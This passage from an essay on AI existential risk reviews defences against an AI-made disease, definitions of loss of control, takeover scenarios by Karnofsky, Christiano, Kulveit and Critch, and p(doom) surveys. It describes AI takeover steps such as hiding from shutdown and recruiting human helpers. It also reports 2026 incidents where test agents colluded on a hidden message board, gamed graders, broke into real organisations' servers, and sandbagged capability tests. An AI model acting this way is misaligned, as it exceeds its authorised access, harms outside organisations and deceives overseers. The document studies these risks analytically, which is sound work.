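An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an eighteenfold reduction would cut even measles to about one new infection per case or fewer. The three figures are guesses, and an engineered disease might spread in ways that these measures affect less, but several imperfect defences can be strong in combination.

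Buterin argues that an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail, though he does not expect people to win easily. The defences would work only if the hostile AI did not already run every country's physical security, could not hack all the defences at once, and had not convinced people that they don't need any. He is optimistic about preventing hacking, because defenders could use advanced AI to find flaws in their software before releasing it. He also wants people to have their own AI systems that warn them of manipulation.

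He admits that his points about disease do not apply to mosquito-sized killer drones. But he doubts that they could win as suddenly as the biological attack in the story, and he finds it easier to see how people could defend against them.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack. His main reply is that the defenders would need an advanced AI they could trust, and none exists in AI 2027's race ending. The most capable systems in that ending are all misaligned, and they control or outcompete the companies that might have built a trustworthy one. These systems could take on many impressive defence projects and quietly neglect the few that would stop them.

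Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, is more hopeful. He suggests asking both human experts and the AI for the 50 most promising defences. If the AI left out a very good idea that the experts had listed, its developers would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo doubts that this would persuade enough people, because poor advice can look like an honest difference of opinion. Davidson's test would take little effort, but it would work only if the experts could recognise a good defence in a field where the AI knew far more than they did.

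They also disagree about timing. Kokotajlo thinks a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. Davidson replies that factories and other physical infrastructure take years to build, so six months might not matter much. His argument is stronger if the AI needs a robot economy before it attacks, as it does in *AI 2027*. An AI that could attack with the help of a few laboratories, as in Clymer's story, would give defenders much less time.

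In the same discussion, Yudkowsky points out that people do not reliably build defences in time. He asks why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of delusions brought on by chatbots. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, makes a more general objection: a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can describe. That may be true, but it applies to every defence, so it does not help in choosing which ones to build.

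Buterin's simplest proposals are the least vulnerable to these replies. Air filters already exist, and a filter with no network connection can't be hacked. People could install them before anyone built a superintelligence, and they would also help against ordinary diseases. His more ambitious ideas, such as a wearable device that makes medicines on demand, would depend on the same advanced AI that people might be unable to trust.

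Kokotajlo also concedes that real events would probably be "a lot less... clean" than the ending he helped to write. The writers wanted to keep it short and simple. He can imagine a messy war instead of a single decisive attack, but he still thinks people would lose, because the AI would be the better strategist and have the stronger position.

Drones would have a larger role in a messy war. If defences against disease saved even one person in ten, 820 million people would survive the attack, a thousand times as many as if the disease killed 99.99 percent. Many would be in organised groups, with working equipment and some warning of what was coming. The AI would then have to hunt down hundreds of millions of people, even if it had chosen disease to avoid doing so.

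## How researchers describe losing control of AI

Most technical accounts of an AI catastrophe start with how people could become unable to correct or stop AI systems, rather than with a decision to exterminate anyone. In these accounts, mass death is one of several possible consequences.

### What the official definition covers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a strict definition of losing control, which covers only general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) and only cases where control is extremely costly or impossible to regain. A swarm of simple drones that kept attacking because of a software fault would be a disaster, but it wouldn't meet this definition.

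The definition does not mention killing. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts this definition, notes that even a permanent loss of control would not always lead to extinction. People might instead live on in a dystopia, or with no influence over anything important.

According to the safety report, the abilities an AI would need to escape control include carrying out long plans by itself, deceiving and persuading people, recognising when it is being tested, evading monitoring and copying itself to other computers. Its opportunity to use them would depend on which systems people connect it to and what they authorise it to do. An agent that manages cloud servers has far more opportunity than a chatbot that answers questions about parcels.

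The report concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving. Some of the experts it cites consider loss of control implausible, because they think AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think it could end in human extinction.

The report covers evidence published before December 2025 and is already partly out of date. It said agents could not yet work by themselves for long periods, although the length of the tasks they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked real computer systems for more than a week.

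Regulators also use the term. A European Union code of practice requires developers of general-purpose AI to assess four systemic risks, including loss of control, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. But there is still no single definition. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, distinguishes three degrees of loss of control by how much harm results and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does little harm and is easy to stop, "bounded" loss of control is serious but can still be stopped, and "strict" loss of control is serious and hard to stop.

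RAND uses a looser definition in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). It requires only that human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences, so an incident could count even if people regained control the next day. The July attacks would probably count as a deviation on Apollo's scale, but they fall well short of the safety report's definition because OpenAI was able to stop them.

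### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky's argument that AI could defeat people by sheer numbers rests on a calculation in a footnote to Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Then

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years

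The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That number is equal to roughly 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves.

The number of copies depends on how much more computation it takes to train a system than to run it. If training took only 10^26 operations and the computation needed to run each copy stayed the same, there would be about 32,000 copies, enough to staff a large company. But Karnofsky expects the first copies to earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each machine, which could quickly bring their number into the billions.

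He then describes how they might overpower humanity:

1. Companies create huge numbers of AIs because they are profitable, and use them throughout the economy.
2. The AIs mostly behave well, so people create more of them and give them more responsibility.
3. Some of them find a place where nobody can shut them down. They might recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or fake normal work on a company's own machines.
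4. From there they make money, develop weapons and break into other computer systems.
5. When they are strong enough to win, AIs in the rest of the world join them.

Karnofsky answers the common objection that software has no body by comparing AI to a population of highly skilled people on another planet, about as large as ours, trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. They would have no bodies here, but they could hire helpers, operate robots remotely and make money by trading, and he thinks we would be right to worry.

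This is a good answer to the claim that software can't gain power, but it doesn't show that the people on the other planet could keep our power stations running after killing everyone who works in them. Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain us, and the last two outcomes would leave people available to work.

He also doubts that competition between AI companies would protect us, since if the AIs all took the same side, it would not matter who owned them. He expects some warning signs, but points out that people in a revolution can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. Building only a few AIs might not be enough either. If the world was full of computers that could run them, a single AI might break into some, copy itself and grow from there.

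Karnofsky's argument is only about whether AI could defeat humanity. He asks readers to assume that AIs coordinate against people "for some weird reason" and leaves the reason for later. Coordination is easier to imagine among copies of one model than among 300 million strangers, because the copies would have similar aims. They would also have similar weaknesses, so a method of detecting disloyalty in one copy would probably work on the rest, and if one copy would reveal the plan for a reward, so would many others.

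### Christiano's two kinds of failure

In *What failure looks like*, written seven years before his warning of September 2026, Paul Christiano (2019) describes a slower loss of control. He calls the malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise a stereotype, and describes two kinds of failure that he thinks are more realistic.

One results from pursuing what is easy to measure. AI gets better at a task by trying many strategies and keeping those that score well, which requires a score. People can easily measure how many crimes are reported, for example, but not how many are prevented. A police force that used AI to improve its figures might go wrong like this:

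1. At first, the best way to improve the figures is to prevent crime, and everyone is pleased.
2. The AI then finds strategies that improve the figures without preventing crime, such as hiding the force's failures or discouraging victims from complaining.
3. People notice and choose a better measure, which works for a while.
4. The system becomes too complicated for people to correct, so they use AI for that as well, and judge it by another score.
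5. The figures look excellent, but nobody can find out how much crime there is.

Christiano expects the same to happen to companies, which could raise profits by manipulating customers, and to legislation that only seems to help people. People really would get richer for a time, and well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others economically and militarily. Human reasoning would gradually lose its influence over society's direction, and people might never all agree that this had happened.

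The other failure involves AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out enormous numbers of possible systems and keeps those that do well. A system that sought influence would do well too, because performing well would get it more responsibility. Developers who rewarded systems for seeming honest would therefore reward the influence-seekers that seemed most honest.

Such systems would be useful and harmless as long as that served them. They would become dangerous once society depended on them so much that it could not recover if many failed at once. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might set off a chain of failures, after which the systems would have more to gain from seizing control than from cooperating. Control could also be lost quietly, and generals might issue an order one day and find that the automated army ignored it.

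Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought it very plausible that training would do so by default. A reason for optimism is that training changes systems gradually, so it might produce a system that roughly does what people want before any system is clever enough to fake doing so. In 2019 he still thought people would probably solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

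One reader objected that the most influential systems would police one another because they would have the most to lose from a catastrophe. Every world leader could in theory launch a coup on the same day, but they don't. Another replied that something similar happened in China in the early twentieth century, when many military commanders became warlords without much coordination. This makes a simultaneous failure believable, but those warlords then spent years fighting one another. AI systems that did the same would be very dangerous to the people around them, though they might not rule the world together.

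In the discussion, a reader complained that the essay gave people the impression that there would be no robot armies. Christiano agreed that they were an important part of the second failure, and said that he counted control of the military as a central example of influence. But he expected people to lose control before robots could defeat a united humanity, because AI would have easier ways to win than a straightforward war. By the time robot armies were killing everyone, he wrote, it would be far too late to prevent the catastrophe.

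### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks influence. They start from the premise that large institutions serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions have needed people to function. Companies need workers, armies need soldiers and governments need taxpayers, and all of these people can refuse to cooperate if they are treated badly enough.

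The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more kinds of work, and organisations that use it outcompete those that don't.
2. Institutions need people less, so a strike or a refusal to serve no longer has much effect.
3. People keep their formal rights, but these count for less. They still vote, for instance, but AI writes the policies and most of what voters read about them.
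4. Losing influence in one area makes it easier to lose it in another. Automated companies can use their wealth to shape politics, and a culture made largely by AI can make further dependence seem normal.
5. Eventually people cannot regain their influence even if most of them want to.

Each decision along the way could be sensible for the person making it. An employer saves money, a minister gets better advice, and a reader gets a more enjoyable story. Nobody has to deceive anyone, and every AI system might do exactly what its user asked.

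Some evidence for the second step comes from countries rich in oil. Political scientists have long argued that governments funded by oil are less accountable than those funded by taxes, because they need their citizens less. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a loss of leverage, at least when citizens lose it only as taxpayers. The argument about AI is that people would also lose their leverage as workers and soldiers at about the same time.

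*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a weakness, because a society whose institutions were failing might struggle to keep building chip factories and data centres, which depend on trade, public order and reliable electricity. People might also resist while their votes still counted, as opponents of new data centres are doing now. Gradual disempowerment is most plausible if life stays comfortable, because then neither collapse nor protest would interrupt it.

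This handover might not stay comfortable for people. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe a similar one, where companies automate to act faster and then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those are faster too. Critch and Russell expect the process to lead to human extinction once the automated industries can sustain an economy without people.

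### How everyone could die without anyone intending it

Critch later turned this idea into a story with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort scenarios in which all or almost all humans are killed into five categories, depending on whether a state, another institution, an individual, an AI or nobody intended to kill.

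The taxonomy places robotic extermination as films show it in the category for AI, but it also includes two stories in which robots do much of the fighting and no AI is trying to wipe out humanity. In the first, states start a drone war. They guard their borders with millions of drones programmed to retaliate automatically when an opponent crosses a line. One violation triggers another, leaders do not want to look weak by backing down, and the drones keep fighting as the people behind them die. In the second, robotics companies are at war with governments, and one company uses drones to release a disease.

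The story in which nobody intends the result begins with ordinary convenience:

1. Language models take over business correspondence, and customers come to prefer them to human staff.
2. Humanoid robots become common as assistants. People grow fond of them, and some countries give them legal rights.
3. AI systems prove to be better at politics than human politicians, first as advisers and later as elected officials.
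4. Robots join the workforce as legal persons and become the main producers and consumers. Most people no longer matter to the economy and have little power as voters.
5. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines become more profitable than crops, so farmland disappears. Most people starve, and machines kill those who rebel.

Machines deliberately kill some people at the end of the story, but Critch and Tsimerman still classify it as unintentional because most people die as a side effect of the machine economy.

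The story's dates are far too early, though a slower timetable would not change the mechanism. In the story, humanoids make up perhaps 2 percent of the human-shaped figures in big cities soon after 2027. A city of ten million people would then have about 200,000 humanoids, more than five times the worldwide shipments Counterpoint counted for the first nine months of 2026.

The most doubtful step is the loss of farmland. Governments subsidise and protect farming even when other uses of the land would pay better, and hungry voters would give them a strong reason to continue. So the story works only if people lose political power before they lose their food. In Critch and Tsimerman's version, people lose that power because robots are allowed to vote, which countries could refuse to permit. Kulveit and colleagues offer a more believable route, in which people keep the vote but voting stops making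 much difference.

### Is intelligence enough?

Toby Walsh's objection to the paperclip machine, that it confuses intelligence with power, applies to some of these accounts too. In his article for the Australian Human Rights Institute, he says a lot of friction in the world stops even very intelligent people from imposing their will on everyone else. Some of that friction is physical, since concrete takes weeks to reach full strength and a drug trial can't finish until patients get better or worse, however clever the designer is.

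The usual reply is that AI would not have to overcome much of this friction, because people are handing it power voluntarily. A company that uses AI to run its factories, for example, already has the planning permission that the paperclip machine would need to obtain. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful, because doing so is profitable. Soldiers, planners and judges can obstruct an AI only if they still do their jobs themselves rather than just approve its recommendations.

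In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse a decision to delegate work to AI. He imagined 100 billion AI "employees" that together would be much more powerful than humanity and could stop people from reversing the decision. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want to reverse it.

Walsh's objection is strong against a sudden takeover by an AI that starts with nothing, but much weaker against gradual disempowerment, in which courts and planning offices could keep working normally while people lost their influence over them. Physical limits would slow that process, but they don't determine who ends up in charge.

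The reply also has a weakness, because people usually hand over power on conditions. A firm that lets an AI agent do its bookkeeping can stop using it next month if someone there still knows how to do the work. The most important factor is therefore how long people keep the skills, staff and legal authority to take a job back. None of the four accounts of losing control includes an estimate of when people would lose these.

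### What agents did in 2025 and 2026

Until 2026, nearly all the evidence about loss of control came from laboratory experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviews 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as deception and self-preservation, and judges loss of control to be "weakly plausible". This rating describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. It means that the studies suggest a risk but have serious limitations, mainly because the experiments were too artificial to show how AI behaves in ordinary use. The only two studies of whether models can copy themselves and survive unaided had conflicting results.

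The review covers systems released up to mid-2025. A year later, agents that were supposed to stay inside test environments got into the systems of real organisations.

The most serious case began with a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but from May some used a shared software service to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. In early July the company rebuilt the service after an outage, which erased the messages, but the agents had a new message board within days.

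They then looked for the answers elsewhere, and between 10 and 13 July they ran their own code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face and obtained some private data. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had solved. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. An OpenAI team had seen some of the early activity in late May, but those who dealt with the outage did not recognise its significance. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) stressed that staff had failed to notice the collusion for weeks.

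OpenAI names reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to get a high score, as a main cause. Many agents had already found an answer by cheating, but they carried on because they expected the grading software to check how they had found it. The software did not check this. The agents broke into another company's servers and gained nothing from it, including points.

The agents also divided up the work. Some looked for security flaws, others looked for passwords, and some gained access that was no use for their own task but might help the group. But agents also got in one another's way, and several refused to take part on ethical grounds. One hesitated because nobody had authorised an attack on a real company, then continued after another agent posted "GO".

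Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had been able to contact had noticed nothing. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, so the models reached these systems without breaking out of the test environment.

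The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was in a simulation, and malicious software it had published ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and it warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases.

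Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts another case at Meta. Cross also reports a UK AI Security Institute study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. This rate is not comparable with Anthropic's far lower one, because the two come from different tests and count different things.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, they also scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. A good result may therefore show only that a model behaves well when it expects to be watched. The case of Mythos 5 complicates this worry because the model mistook the real internet for a test, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. It then did real damage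 that it had reasoned would be unacceptable outside a simulation.

### Which steps the incidents support

*SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, warns against confusing single unauthorised acts in controlled settings with loss of control, which occurs only when people cannot reliably correct the system. The summer's incidents reached beyond controlled settings, but the companies could still stop the agents once they noticed. The incidents are best treated as evidence about particular steps in the four accounts.

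The incidents the companies reported support Karnofsky's claims that many AIs can coordinate without permission and break into servers. They give much weaker support to his claims about AIs getting money and safe places to run. Mythos 5 at one point needed a phone number to publish its software. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, but they all failed, and it then found an email provider that did not ask for a number. None of the companies reported that its agents had recruited human allies or established a base that nobody could shut down.

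The incidents closely fit Christiano's account of measurable goals, since OpenAI's agents pursued a score instead of the purpose of the test. The agents that gathered passwords for the group also showed a trace of influence-seeking. But he describes systems that behave well for years while they wait for an opportunity, whereas these agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI had monitoring software that could read their written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests, so the agents did not have to evade it. The company thinks the software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

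They provide very little evidence about gradual disempowerment. Better evidence would be an organisation that tried to take work back from AI and found that it couldn't. OpenAI's response suggests that reversal is still possible, at least for an AI company. It paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold, at what it called significant cost. The later steps of Critch and Tsimerman's story, such as robots with votes and the end of farming, have not been tested.

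No agent in these cases was reported to have tried to hurt anyone or take over a weapon, so the break-ins are not evidence of an aim to kill. They do make one part of command more plausible, because software that can enter a company's servers might also enter an army's.

### Speed, warning and prevention

The accounts also differ from the films in how quickly things go wrong. In its *Q&A* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, borrows Ernest Hemingway's description of going bankrupt to say that people would lose control "gradually, and then suddenly". In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, IST likewise expects the problem to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over decisions and over social and economic life. It ranks the warning signs on a scale that ends at level five, where attempts to correct the system no longer work.

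A slow loss of control gives people more time to respond, but less reason to do so on any particular day. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that convinces everybody of the danger. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and changed its practices in response. It is much less certain that governments will treat the incident as a warning.

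The right precautions depend on which account is correct. Somani and colleagues want governments to prepare emergency plans, as they do for other disasters. Such plans would help if thousands of AI copies suddenly stopped obeying, but would help little against gradual disempowerment, because there may never be a clear moment to declare an emergency. Keeping AI away from weapons would make robotic extermination harder, but would do almost nothing to stop people from losing influence over their economies and governments. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately propose no solutions, so the precautions given below for their story are those that would interrupt it.

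| | Robotic extermination | Karnofsky | Christiano | Kulveit and colleagues | Critch and Tsimerman's unintended case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | An AI, or several working together | Hundreds of millions of AI copies | AI systems that companies and governments rely on | People and institutions that adopt AI | Companies, voters and robots |
| Why? | People are in its way, or it hates them | Left open | Training rewards measurable results and may favour influence-seeking | Competition and convenience | Profit, convenience and sympathy for robots |
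| By what means? | Armed drones and other robots | Money, hacking and human allies, then weapons | Manipulation, then possibly a chain of automation failures | Institutions stop needing people | Machines displace farming and people starve |
| How fast? | A quick attack, then years of searching for survivors | Quiet preparation, then a quick takeover | Slow decline, possibly with a sudden collapse | Gradually, with no single turning point | Several years |
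| Are robots needed? | Yes, as weapons and to replace workers | Not at first | Not to lose control, but they may follow | No | Yes, as workers |
| What warning would there be? | Mass production of weapons, unless the AI seizes existing ones | Scattered incidents that seem manageable | Small failures and good figures that people don't trust | Many small signs that are easy to explain away | Falling human incomes, then food shortages |
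| What could prevent it? | Weapons that need human crews and stay on separate networks | Secure servers and monitoring that works on every copy | Better measures of success, independent monitoring and less dependence on automation | Laws and institutions that preserve human influence | Protecting farmland and people's political power |

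## What the probability estimates measure

The main surveys of AI risk cover human extinction by any means, and usually also futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. None includes a question about killer drones. People in the AI industry usually call the estimates p(doom), short for the probability of doom. A p(doom) of 10 percent might refer to the chance that everyone dies, or to the chance that eight billion people live comfortably under machines they cannot overrule.

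### What the surveys asked

The best-known figures come from an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues, about 15 percent of those contacted. Random subsets of respondents answered different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

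| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

People who cite these results often leave out the second half of the question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, calls the 14.4 percent an "extinction risk", although respondents may have been thinking mainly of disempowerment.

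The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, but each version had the same median in 2022. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. Those who saw example odds of other unlikely events gave much lower answers.

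The AI Impacts survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Toby Walsh notes in his article for the Australian Human Rights Institute that AI has already solved one. Researchers who were so wrong about the pace of progress might give very different answers about risk today. The journal version, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in October 2025, isn't a newer survey, because it uses the answers from 2022 and 2023.

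A 2022 forecasting tournament distinguished extinction from lesser disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited experts on various global risks and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI alone, the medians were 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

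Both groups therefore thought that killing a tenth of humanity was far more likely than killing everyone, which is consistent with how hard it would be to reach the last survivors. But their estimates for AI differed by a factor of eight, and participants in a later project disagreed even more. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, among 22 participants, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Superforecasters have earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, while many experts on a danger chose to study it because they already took it seriously.

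The choice of respondents can change the result as much as the wording does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, using a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the mean among AI researchers. These respondents had chosen to attend an event about extinction, so they were not a typical sample.

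### What the newer surveys add

Several recent surveys measure concern, or willingness to accept risk, rather than probability. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, most of whom had worked in government, between April and July 2026. They recruited participants through professional networks, so people interested in AI risk may be overrepresented.

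The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 percent of respondents thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had already reached the highest level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. This figure compares each respondent's estimate with the risk they would accept, so it does not show that they expected a catastrophe. Someone who would accept a 1 percent risk and estimated it at 2 percent would be in the 61 percent, while someone who would accept 20 percent and estimated it at 15 would not.

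The practitioners also ranked threats to national security. Seventy-two percent put misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three, and 39 percent included people gradually ceding agency to AI. The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, so the answers don't reflect that news.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threats were not their main worry. The answers are useful evidence about priorities, but a researcher could worry most about misinformation because it is already happening and still think AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity.

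Many experts also know little about the arguments behind the estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78 percent of the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's name for the argument from instrumental goals.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing panel called LEAP. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a wave of questions about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population. One question asks about a catastrophe from any source, and another asks about one directly caused by AI. These questions are clearer than asking about "doom", but a catastrophe just over the threshold would leave about 7.4 billion people alive.

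Even careful forecasters can misdescribe their own questions. LEAP at first reported a 23 percent probability of rapid AI progress. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, critics pointed out that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030, and the institute corrected its report. A forecast that 23 percent of a panel will call progress rapid is not the same as a 23 percent chance that progress will be rapid.

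### What individuals have said

Individual estimates also cover different outcomes and periods. Hubinger and Christiano made the statements below in autumn 2026, after Coxon's resignation, while the figures for Hinton, Amodei and LeCun date from 2025 or earlier.

| Person | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | The next decade | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction | Three decades | 10–20% |
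| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk", with no figure |
| Dario Amodei | A catastrophic outcome | Not specified | 10–25% |
| Yann LeCun | "Doom" | Not specified | Less than 0.01% |

Hubinger states the outcome most clearly but doesn't mention a method. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his phrase "within the next decade" and objects that such numbers make a guess sound scientific. Her article then gives the deadline as 2030, about six years too early.

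Hinton largely agrees with her about the numbers. According to Axios, he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The period in the table comes from *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), in which three of five experts answered no.

In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. In November, according to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of AI takeover within three years, but neither statement forecasts extinction.

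Christiano's older estimates depend heavily on the outcome. In 2023 he gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future, by any means, within ten years of building powerful AI. He put AI takeover at 22 percent and the death of most humans within those ten years at 20 percent. A journalist could accurately quote any of the three as his estimate of "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the 46 percent alongside other people's figures for different outcomes.

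LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and founder of AMI Labs, is the best-known sceptic. His figure in the table is from the same list, but Axios also reports him saying that any guess is a wild one and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". At the other extreme, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99 percent. Informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, so they are better read as summaries of what those people believe than as measurements of the world. The estimates can still be sincere, and someone who believes the chance of extinction is 10 percent has good reason to act differently from someone who believes it is 0.01 percent.

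### How Carlsmith reached 5 percent

Most of these people gave an overall probability without showing how they reached it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calculated his from the probabilities of six premises about what would happen by 2070. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
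| Building highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
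| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

All six of Carlsmith's premises could come true and leave everyone alive and well, because he uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the individual premises. For the original estimate, he had tried low and high values for each premise and got totals from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate had also moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. The premises are more useful than the total because a reader who disagrees can find the premise they dispute, change its probability and recalculate the total.

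### From a broad risk to a particular story

The same method works for aim, command, reach and independence. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an AI will aim to kill everyone, a 20 percent chance that such an AI will command enough weapons, a 5 percent chance that its drones can then reach everyone, and a 50 percent chance that the machines can carry on for as long as they need to. The probability of the whole story is

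0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. The same person might consistently put the chance of extinction by AI at 5 percent, because that also includes disease, starvation and methods nobody has thought of. Whatever numbers they choose, this order must hold:

P(AI exterminates humanity with drones) ≤ P(AI causes extinction) ≤ P(AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment)

Most surveys ask about the last of these. A respondent who answers 5 percent could therefore put the probability of the drone scenario anywhere from 0 to 5 percent. Turchin's guess of about 1 percent for extinction by drone swarms addresses the scenario much more directly, but it includes swarms that human commanders use deliberately or launch by mistake.

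People often get this order wrong because details make a story easier to imagine. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Forecasters gave a higher probability when the question also included a Soviet invasion of Poland, even though both events then had to happen. A film about killer drones could have a similar effect because it supplies a weapon, a motive and a victim.

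The opposite mistake is to reject the drone story and conclude that the broad risk is gone. In the invented example, drones account for 0.05 of the 5 percentage points, so proving that they could never exterminate humanity would lower the chance of extinction by AI to 4.95 percent. Even that reduction may be too large, because an AI that couldn't succeed with drones might use a disease instead.

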